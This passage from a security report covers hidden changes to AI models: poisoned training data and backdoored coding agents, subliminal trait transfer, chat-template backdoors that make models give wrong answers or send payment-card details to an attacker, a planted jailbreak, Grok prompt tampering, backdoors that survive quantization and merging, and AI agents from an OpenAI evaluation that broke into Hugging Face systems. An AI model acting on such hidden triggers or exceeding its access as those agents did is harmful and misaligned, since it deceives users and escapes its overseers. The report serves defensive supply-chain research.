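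The attack was also visible in the models' reasoning (their working notes), where they wrote that they had recognized the trigger before acting on it. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks from the poisoned sessions, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1 percent or less. A person reading an agent's reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of noticing this backdoor. Future backdoors may not be as easy to notice this way, since Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked completely innocent.

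Testing a model before use can also miss a backdoor because of the software around the model. A *harness* is the program that carries out a model's tool requests and returns the results. Syros and colleagues recorded the training sessions in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, where the backdoor succeeded in 97 percent of trials with the smaller model and 91 percent with the larger. The figures were 37 and 63 percent in OpenAI's Codex. They then trained versions to carry out the attack only if the harness offered a tool specific to Claude Code. The attack succeeded in 63 and 95 percent of trials with the tool present, and never without it. A company could therefore test such a model in a harness that lacks the tool, see nothing go wrong even when the trigger appears, and still be exposed to the attack when it uses the model in Claude Code.

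### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments above, the behavior was written out somewhere in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through data that has no apparent connection to it. They instructed a model, the *teacher*, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding any output that contained more than numbers, they fine-tuned a second model, the *student*, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. A teacher's harmful tendencies could also pass to its student through numbers. Transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

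A short calculation explains why the shared base matters. Suppose that both models start from weights $\theta_0$ and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to them. For some input, let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's output responds to small changes in the weights around $\theta_0$. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's, using squared error, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Comparing the direction of this change with the teacher's gives

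$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and usually move partly in the same direction, whatever the input is about. This argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, because the difference between their outputs is then no longer $J\Delta$.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this, but their proof covers a single small training step, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer in a full training run. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect in other models and found it fragile. The effect depended mostly on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently, and rewording the prompts was often enough to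 suppress it. Ordinary data processing might therefore remove an accidental transfer, but an attacker could look for methods that survive it.

Two later findings give further reason to doubt that reading the training data is enough to detect hidden changes. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger and the behavior from a wider pattern in the data, though neither appears in any training example. The Phantom Transfer attack passes a bias through ordinary-looking answers and can survive attempts to filter or paraphrase them.

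### The DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 cases

Both publicly discussed cases outside the laboratory involve jailbreaks by Pliny the Liberator, but Pliny is known to have planted text deliberately only in the DeepSeek case, using public code repositories.

For their claim about DeepSeek R1, Banerjee and Aarne rely on *Poison in the Pipeline* by Marco Figueroa and Pliny. Pliny is a good source on what the attack was meant to do, but the claim that it worked needs evidence beyond Pliny's word. Banerjee and Aarne also write that Pliny placed the text in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, so any text in the original model's training data was almost certainly online in 2024, and the date needs correcting unless the claim concerns a later version.

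A successful jailbreak does not by itself prove that training created a backdoor. Many jailbreaks work on models that were not trained on them, and a chat service with web search could have found Pliny's text while answering. R1's weights are public, so anyone can rule out web search by running the model offline. Researchers could test whether training on Pliny's prompt mattered by comparing it with new prompts of similar length and style. The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without the repositories, but DeepSeek has not published the training data.

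Similar doubts apply to Grok 4, which can search X while it answers. Repeated exposure to Pliny's jailbreaks in training could plausibly explain why it reacted to such a short prompt. The 250-document result makes this more plausible, since there were probably far more than 250 relevant posts. However, outsiders have neither the weights nor the list of posts that Grok's developer, xAI, trained it on, so they can only infer the cause from how the model behaved.

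### What signed datasets and data records can show

A signature on a dataset helps a developer detect changes made after signing, for example while the data is in storage between the supplier and the developer. A *data record* lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it, its hash and, for synthetic text, which model generated it. In the table, we assume that such records existed and were accurate and complete.

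| Case | What the signature would show | What the data record would add | What both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text (Souly and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | The developer trained on the text it had collected | The website and collection date of each document | That a few of the documents were poisoned |
| Poisoned coding sessions (Syros and colleagues) | Any change made after signing | Who supplied the sessions | Poisoning by the supplier before signing |
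| Subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues) | The number lists were unchanged | Which model generated them | The teacher's preference for owls |
| DeepSeek R1 | The repository text was authentic | Whether Pliny's text was in the data, and from which repository | Whether the text caused the jailbreak |
| Grok 4 | The posts were authentic | Which jailbreak posts were in the data | Whether they caused the reaction, or anyone intended it |

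In most of these cases the signature would have been valid, because the poison was in the data before anyone signed it. The record would have been more useful, but mainly after someone became suspicious. DeepSeek could have searched it for Pliny's text and removed the repositories before training the next model. Mada's extra line would have been just as easy to find, but searching the number lists for the word "owl" would have found nothing.

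Users also need evidence that the model was trained on the signed dataset. An attacker could sign a clean dataset, train on a different one, and publish the signature with the poisoned checkpoint. Ruling this out requires proof of which data the developer used in training, which is harder than signing files.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on secret loyalties, recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. This would make it harder for an insider to slip in unrecorded examples, and would let auditors consult the saved data when they examine the finished model. An attacker with access to a half-trained model might get around such a system by fine-tuning a secretly loyal copy, comparing its weights with the original's, and searching for innocent-looking data that would push the original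 in the same direction. The note suggests that researchers test this attack, but does not claim that it would work.

Forethought suggests that companies add data generated partway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its source. The same rule would help against subliminal learning. A developer that records which model generated each synthetic example could exclude examples from any model that shares a base with the one being trained, unless the developer has good reason to trust that model.

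## Hidden changes to system prompts and chat templates

Someone can edit a deployed model's system prompt or chat template to change how it behaves without changing its weights. Both add text that the user never sees. A chat model bases each answer on all the text it receives, so a sentence added to either one can change the answer.

### How a conversation becomes text

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. The software around the model stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. The chat template turns this list into a single text, with special markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Models use different markers, sometimes even when they share a base model, so each model comes with its own template.

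Most chat templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, the template for Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines and runs again for every new message.

Suppose a company's system prompt is "You are a helpful cooking assistant" and a user asks how to make pancakes. The original template puts the system prompt before the question and adds markers around each. If someone changes the template to insert "Give all quantities in grams" after the system prompt, the recipe comes back in grams, even though the chat window still shows only the question and the company's copy of its system prompt is unchanged.

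The extra line could also insert the sentence only when the question mentions baking, which would make it a backdoor. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define such a template precisely. If $T(m)$ is the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

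where $\tau$ is the trigger, $\pi$ is the hidden instruction and $+$ joins two pieces of text. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so it behaves exactly as before. Even the Lazarus edit to a few neurons slightly shifted a model's ordinary predictions, but a template backdoor doesn't shift them at all.

The attacker doesn't need to train the model, because the developer has already trained it to follow instructions in the system message. The attacker only has to write an instruction in plain language and publish the altered copy. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that needs no training.

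### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They added fewer than ten lines to each template, instructing the model to give plausible but wrong answers when the trigger appeared. Each model then answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger.

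With the altered template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. Results varied between models:

| Model | Accuracy, original template without trigger | Accuracy, altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
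| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla arrived in the United States. The experiment essentially measured instruction following, since the models were clearly told to answer wrongly and most did. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better were also more vulnerable, though they do not claim to have shown causation. If this pattern holds, switching to a more capable model could make the attack more effective.

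In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so in about 90 percent of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81 percent when it was in a hidden comment, and 67 percent when it was encoded. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 80 percent, but only the first two versions reached that level. No model included the address without the trigger.

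Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. Success rates differed by less than 5 percent on average, which is unsurprising because all four engines run the template before the model receives any input.

The attack also worked on agents. One altered template made a shopping agent send test payment-card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, while the purchase went through normally. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attempts to hijack agents, the attack succeeded in 61 percent of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 69 percent with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. In every successful run with Qwen, the model's reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so someone reading it could have noticed the attack. The same was true of the poisoned coding agents that Syros and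 colleagues trained.

Defenses against prompt injection hardly helped, because they check user messages and documents for suspicious text, whereas the template adds its instruction to the system message. The only defense that made much difference reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent in another benchmark, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

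Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's automatic security scans raised no warning, because they look for malware and not for an extra English sentence in a template. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, reported that Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could mislead visitors who checked by putting a clean template there and an altered one in the file most people download. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a matter of how its site displays templates and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

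### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

The first large search for such attacks found none. James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk examined templates from about 157,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. *Trust at Inference Time* calls template poisoning a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

That had changed by November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün notes that the "victims" in the title are downloads. One person can download a model several times, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

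Three of the models had a backdoor much like those Fogel and colleagues tested. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The other two came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows *trojan*, a program that secretly gives an attacker control of the computer, after the weights, where model software doesn't read it. Loading the file did not start the trojan. Mir2k uploaded the files, with the trojans already in them, on November 22 and 24. Their templates were clean, and the models behaved normally until November 26, when Mir2k replaced the templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it.

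Someone who checked a Mir2k template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, but they would have received the malicious template later if their software automatically fetched the newest version. Keeping the earlier file would have avoided the new template but left the trojan on their disk. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) therefore advises companies to record the version and hash of each model they have checked, distribute only that file internally, and check every new version. Comparing hashes would have shown that Mir2k's files changed on November 26, and comparing the templates would have shown what changed in them.

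The total of 2,428 downloads overstates how many people were exposed to the complete attack. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of those downloads, based on figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Anyone who downloaded these models before November 26 received the trojan without the instruction to start it.

These findings come from one researcher's report, and KIberblick has confirmed only part of it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but a model from the second account was still available on another hub, Ollama. Its hash matched one that Düzgün had listed for a malicious file, so the same file had reached a second hub. KIberblick did not download the file and has not confirmed what it does. There may be more than five malicious models, since an automated scan can miss a template if its author has disguised the added code.

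### The Grok system prompt incidents

The company that runs a chatbot can edit the chatbot's system prompt at any time, and the next answer will follow the new text. Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X.

In February, Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post in which Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

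The second incident began on May 14, when someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. If Grok had made these claims only when people asked about South Africa, users might have taken them for an ordinary bias in the model.

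xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

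Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said that a code update on July 7 at about 11 p.m. Pacific time had brought back outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to KEYT, the instructions xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and should reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

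xAI kept its promise to publish the prompts, but incompletely. It put them on GitHub in May, and on July 15 it published new edits there in response to other problems with Grok 4, which Willison describes. However, Willison found that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history, although xAI itself said that Grok had been following it. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it do so automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The repository was still public in 2026, but this doesn't establish that its contents match what Grok receives. Outsiders would need some way to check the running service.

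There is less evidence about the other two promises, review and monitoring. xAI has not shown outsiders how its review works, and a review of prompt edits might not have caught July's instructions, which arrived through a code update. xAI reported noticing bad answers on the morning of July 8, but the bot apparently stayed on until about 3 p.m. that day, 16 hours after the update. If the promised monitoring team was already at work, it did not get the bot switched off quickly.

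Even so, xAI disclosed more than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, along with a log of changes.

Published system prompts can leave a lot out. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions and found that the leaked ones were five to eight times as long. Instructions for using tools made up a much larger share of the leaked versions, which plausibly explains the difference and is no sign of wrongdoing. Still, a reader of the published prompt could not notice a hidden change in the part Anthropic omits.

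### Why readable text still goes unchecked

A hidden instruction in a prompt or template is much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights. A reviewer can compare two versions and see every added line, without special equipment or knowledge of machine learning. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the template in a downloaded GGUF file with the original developer's. A company can also ignore the template in the file and use one it has reviewed itself, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

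Such comparisons produce false alarms, because people often have good reasons to edit a template. jondale's two disclosed edits to Olmo's template would show up as differences, and someone would have to read them to see that they were harmless. Fogel and colleagues think these false alarms make a simple comparison impractical across a whole hub. It seems more manageable for a company that uses only a few models, because the company needs to read each template once and then only the changes.

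Reviewers also can't always tell what an instruction will do by reading it. They would question an instruction to give wrong answers, but might well approve one to match the tone of a post. An instruction to match tone contributed to Grok's extremist replies in July. Reviewers therefore need to test a new prompt as well as read it, and *Configuration, Not Conscience* recommends keeping every version and repeating the same tests after each edit.

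Frequent edits make changes to system prompts harder to track. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, documents several edits to one Grok prompt in one week of July 2025. Companies' usual records may not cover such edits. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) points out that model cards and datasheets, the standard documents describing models and datasets, neither include the prompts that organizations use nor set out a way to review changes to them.

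Signatures can also miss changes to the chat template. A GGUF file usually contains both the weights and the template, so a signature on the file covers both. Models in the Safetensors format keep the template in a separate file, which an attacker could replace without invalidating a signature on the weights. Signing all the model's files together would prevent this, but the signature still wouldn't cover a system prompt that the deploying company writes later.

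## How a hidden change spreads to downstream deployments

A hidden change in one published model can reach people who have never heard of that model. For example, a company might run a quantized copy of someone's fine-tuned version of it and know only the uploader's name. A change spreads this way only if other people copy the altered model or build on it, the behavior survives their modifications, and nobody traces it to its source in time to stop it.

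Most of the research examines whether backdoors survive downstream processing. Researchers typically plant a backdoor, process the model as an ordinary user would, and measure how often the trigger still works. The result depends heavily on the type of processing and on whether the attacker prepared for it.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its system prompt when the input met a length condition. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of classifying news articles, it still leaked its prompt in about 40 percent of triggered cases. An attacker who could keep trying would need two or three attempts on average. The model classified 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a company that tested only classification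 would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Other results vary widely. Ordinary fine-tuning erased about a third of the backdoors in one of the agent experiments described earlier, while the reinforcement learning that Syros and colleagues applied to their coding agents made the backdoor slightly more reliable. Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents one for successive rounds of clean training, first on the task the attacker used to plant it and then on code and mathematics. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) does something similar for software agents that go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

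A user's own fine-tuning can activate hidden behavior. In *Watch your steps* (2025), the compromised models behaved normally when published and misbehaved only after users fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attack worked across different datasets, training lengths and training methods. A hub that tested the published model would have found nothing wrong, and the user who fine-tuned it might look responsible for the result.

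### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values. If these are spread evenly from −0.08 to 0.08, neighboring values are $0.16/15 \approx 0.0107$ apart, and rounding moves a weight $w$ to a value $Q(w)$ no more than half that distance away:

$$|w - Q(w)| \le 0.0053$$

Weights of 0.0131 and 0.0127 would both round to 0.016. Real formats choose the allowed values separately for small blocks of weights, but the effect is similar. Rounding may erase a hidden change made up of many tiny differences, while one made up of larger differences is more likely to remain.

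Rounding weights to eight bits, which allow 256 values, changes them much less than rounding to fewer bits. In a test on small image classifiers in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an ordinary backdoor worked 94.9 percent of the time at full precision and more than 90 percent of the time at eight bits.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found a less orderly pattern in vision-language models, which take both images and text. AI agents had planted the backdoors by editing the weights directly. In one text-reading model, PaliGemma, the backdoor still worked in 96 percent of cases with four-bit weights but never with eight-bit weights, even though eight-bit weights are closer to the originals. In another model, Qwen2-VL, the trigger no longer produced the attacker's chosen text at four bits, but it still corrupted every answer. Testing a model at one precision is therefore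 weak evidence of how it will behave at another.

In some of the other edited models, quantization removed the backdoor but also broke the model. The edited version of ShieldGemma, a content filter, labeled every input "Safe" when quantized to four bits. The unedited version worked normally at the same precision, so the edit caused the failure. For a content filter, this failure is arguably worse than the backdoor because harmful material gets through without a trigger, but a routine test would reveal it.

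Quantization can also act as the trigger. Because many different sets of weights round to the same values, a model can behave well before rounding and badly after it. *AGENTQ* (2026) tested an agent by loading the same file at 16-bit and four-bit precision. When given a harmless request to calculate an investment return, the agent made the correct tool call in all ten runs at each precision. At four bits, it also made an unwanted call to a second tool every time. It never did this at 16 bits, though with only ten runs the true rate could still be as high as about 26 percent. Because the file was the same in both cases, its hash and any signature on it would have been the same too.

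The experiment also exposed a weakness in how people test agents. The clean test examples offered the agent only the tools relevant to each task, which never included the unwanted tool. A company's real system is more likely to offer all its tools for every request, so an agent tested on the clean examples could look safer than it would be in use.

This kind of attack matters for hubs because people other than the developer make many of the quantized copies there. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates it for GGUF, the format of jondale's copy of Olmo. Someone could carefully convert a compromised model to GGUF, honestly describe each step, and unknowingly publish a copy that misbehaves. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) extends the attack to an adapter that leaves the base model unchanged, and the attacker doesn't need to know which quantization settings the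 victim will use.

As *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out, tests at the original precision never trigger a backdoor that is activated by quantization. A company has to test the quantized copy it will run. Those tests could still miss a backdoor that also requires a particular phrase.

### Merging

People merge models to combine their skills without further training. In one common method, task arithmetic, they start from the weights $\theta_0$ of a shared base and add the changes that fine-tuning made in each model, scaled by a factor $\lambda$:

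$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\left[(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + (\theta_2 - \theta_0)\right]$$

If only the first model has a backdoor, merging can disable it. A $\lambda$ below 1 scales down the change that produced the backdoor, and the second model's changes may interfere with it. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in Llama-3-8B fell from 100 percent to zero after merging. Another attack, designed for merging, fell from 100 percent to nearly zero at one strength. At a higher strength it succeeded every time, but it also damaged the merged model's performance, which might reveal the attack. The paper's own attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across three models and four merging methods, with little loss of performance.

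*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) presents a backdoor that works only after the altered model is merged with another. The altered model, based on Qwen-3.5-9B, never complied with harmful requests in the tests, even with the trigger. After it was merged with OmniCoder-9B, a coding model, the merged model complied with 92 to 96 percent of the triggered requests, judging by keywords in its answers. This held for values of $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 1.4, so the attacker didn't have to guess how the user would merge the models. Without the trigger, the merged model complied with at most 1.7 percent of harmful requests.

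Even someone who knew the trigger would have found nothing by trying it on the altered model before merging. As with quantization, a clean result applies only to the exact model that was tested.

### Distillation and training on a model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger model, without having to copy any of its weights. In the fuller form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. A developer who can see only the teacher's answers can still train the student on those.

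In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) planted a simple backdoor in teacher models with three or four billion weights. The backdoor made a teacher refuse an ordinary request if it contained a certain rare string, the trigger. They then distilled each teacher into a student with between half a billion and one billion weights, using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger, either at a random place or at the end. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused, averaged over three teachers. The last column is for requests with other meaningless strings in place of the trigger.

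| Model family | Place of trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, with other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen | End | 100% | 95% | 44% |
| Llama | Random | 100% | 47% | 28% |
| Llama | End | 100% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemma | Random | 100% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma | End | 100% | 97% | 17% |

The backdoor passed to the students almost intact when the trigger came at the end. When the trigger was placed at random, the students' refusal rate ranged from 16 to 79 percent. The Qwen students, at 16 percent, refused just as often when they saw other strings, so their rate is not evidence of even a weak backdoor.

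Students could also learn the backdoor from the training data alone. Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the 150 triggered prompts and their refusals. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students refused 87 to 93 percent of triggered requests. A developer who found this backdoor in a student might blame the teacher and replace it, then get the same backdoor again from the same data. To tell the two causes apart, Sumit and colleagues recommend training a comparison student without the teacher.

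Without the teacher, the Qwen student refused about 10 percent of requests with the trigger at the end. It refused 62 percent when trained only on the teacher's text, and 95 percent when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. The triggered examples were the same with and without the teacher's text, so the increase from 10 to 62 percent must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that another model's writing is easier for a small student to imitate than human writing, which leaves the student more capacity to learn the poisoned examples.

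The backdoor did not pass to any student when none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) also found that earlier backdoors mostly failed to transfer, because their triggers rarely occur in ordinary text. But when De Muri and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger combined more common tokens, it passed to students in experiments with four model families. Keeping suspicious strings out of the prompts is therefore a good precaution against a crude backdoor, but not against an attacker who expects distillation. Filtering the answers also has limits, because a student that shares a base model with its teacher can pick up a trait from apparently unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning.

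### Reuse on Hugging Face

The damage from a hidden change also depends on how many people build on the altered model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as of January 2026. The database flags models for problems such as files that can run code when loaded and suspicious operations built into a model's structure. These problems mostly differ from the hidden changes in the experiments above, but a model with a backdoor in its weights could spread by the same routes.

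Reuse of the flagged models was very uneven. Only 136, or 0.8 percent, had any declared "children", meaning models fine-tuned from them. Those 136 had 419 children, and just four of the parents accounted for 206, or almost half. One of the four, a sentiment classifier, had 24 children, which received 11,925 of the 22,963 downloads across all 419. An attacker who altered a random flagged model would therefore probably affect no derived models, but altering one of a few popular models could affect dozens.

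The true number of children is probably higher, because uploaders don't always name the model they started from. Of the flagged models, 77.8 percent declared no parent. Some of these were presumably trained from scratch, so that figure is an upper limit on the share with an undeclared parent. The rate for Hugging Face as a whole could also be different. Sometimes the information exists but not in a form that software can easily use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, instructs its human annotators to look for a model's parent in the model's description, repository or accompanying paper.

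The same study counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits that model's weights. By that definition, Sumit and colleagues' smallest Qwen student descends from the original half-billion-weight Qwen model, not from the teacher that gave it the backdoor. An accurate record of how models share weights would therefore omit the link to the teacher, which an investigator would need to trace the backdoor.

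Security flags usually did not carry over to downstream models either. Only 43 of the 419 children had one. Some of the others may have been safe, but most of the sentiment classifier's 24 children had never been scanned, and only four of them had switched to the safer Safetensors format.

### Why blocking one file is not a recall

A simple example with assumed numbers shows how large the problem could become. Suppose that a base model with a backdoor has 200 fine-tuned versions, and that each of those has 10 quantized copies. The backdoor survives in 60 percent of the fine-tuned models. Where it does, it also survives in 95 percent of their quantized copies. The number of affected artifacts, including the base, is

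$$1 + (200 \times 0.6) + (200 \times 0.6 \times 10 \times 0.95) = 1 + 120 + 1{,}140 = 1{,}261$$

This 60 percent is a share of models, whereas the experiments above measured how often a trigger worked in a single model. The fine-tuned model in *MetaBackdoor*, which leaked its prompt 40 percent of the time, would count as one affected model.

Now suppose someone discovers the backdoor and the hub blocks the base model's hash. This blocks only one file. Fine-tuning and quantization change a model's bytes, so none of the other 1,260 affected files has the same hash. A scanner that searched every hub for the blocked hash could report that the model was gone while those files were still available.

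To recall the rest, the hub needs lineage records that connect each model to the one it came from. With complete records, the hub could find all 2,200 descendants, of which 940 would be unaffected. It would then have to test them all or at least warn their owners. A gap in one model's records would also hide the models derived from it. If a quarter of the affected fine-tuned models did not name their base, the hub would miss those 30 models and their 285 affected quantized copies, even if every copy named the fine-tuned model it came from.

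*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer missing lineage links from the models themselves. This could help in a recall, though a wrongly inferred link would send investigators to the wrong models. Tracing is also harder because some hidden behavior appears only after conversion. An investigator who traces a misbehaving copy back to its base model might test the base, find nothing, and wrongly clear it.

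### How copies reach a deployment

Removing a model from its original page doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Other hubs and companies' internal servers may hold *mirrors*, copies kept so that users can download a model faster or without depending on the original site. The file from Düzgün's list that remained on Ollama is one example. People also distribute models inside container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Nguyen and colleagues found five code repositories that distributed images containing the flagged sentiment classifier. Anyone who already had one of these images would keep the classifier even if Hugging Face deleted it.

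Someone can also receive a different model without choosing to, which was the danger with the Mir2k templates. Software that downloads a model by a floating version name such as "latest" gets whatever the publisher uploaded most recently. Tan and colleagues propose attaching claims about a model to a hash of its contents, so that nobody can substitute another file under the same name. But if a company fixes its version by hash and that version is compromised, the company will keep running it after the publisher has replaced it, unless somebody tells the company to update.

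Few developers seem to take such precautions with the flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed code from 817 repositories that used them, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check on where the model came from. Some developers had explicitly allowed the model's repository to run its own code on their computers.

A model's address on a hub can pass to a new owner. The address usually consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register its name, that person can upload a different model at the old address, and software that still uses the address will download it. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called this *model namespace reuse* and showed that it could affect models offered through Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The attacker doesn't have to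 break into the original account or persuade anyone to choose a new model. Software that checks each download against a recorded hash of the original file would reject the replacement.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder who could alter files on a hub directly would not need any of these routes. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they reached an internal database, service credentials, production clusters, a small number of source code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared to be connected to benchmark solutions. They also gained write access to some systems, so tampering was possible.

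Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It makes a stronger claim about the company's own container images and software packages, calling them "verified clean". Hugging Face later explained part of the check in a technical report. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the published images and packages matched their expected hashes, and a review of the source code repositories found no unauthorized changes.

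Neither the disclosure nor noze's account explains how Hugging Face checked the models. Comparing hashes would work for them too, but only if the company had recorded every file's hash before the intrusion and stored the record where the intruders couldn't alter it. Logs of uploads and edits could provide other evidence, but again only if the intruders hadn't changed them. A publisher who had kept its own model's hash elsewhere could download the file again and check it without relying on Hugging Face.

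## What a signature on a model proves

Users usually can't check a hub's copy of a model the way its publisher can, because the only hashes they have come from the hub. If the publisher signs the hashes, anyone who knows which signer to expect can check a copy from any hub, mirror or container image.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation, through which companies develop security tools for open-source software, published it in June 2025. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work.

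### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

OMS treats a model as a folder of files, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. The signing program computes a hash of every file $f_i$ and lists the hashes in a *manifest* $M$, next to the files' names. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key:

$$M = \{(\text{name}_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (\text{name}_n, H(f_n))\}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(M))$$

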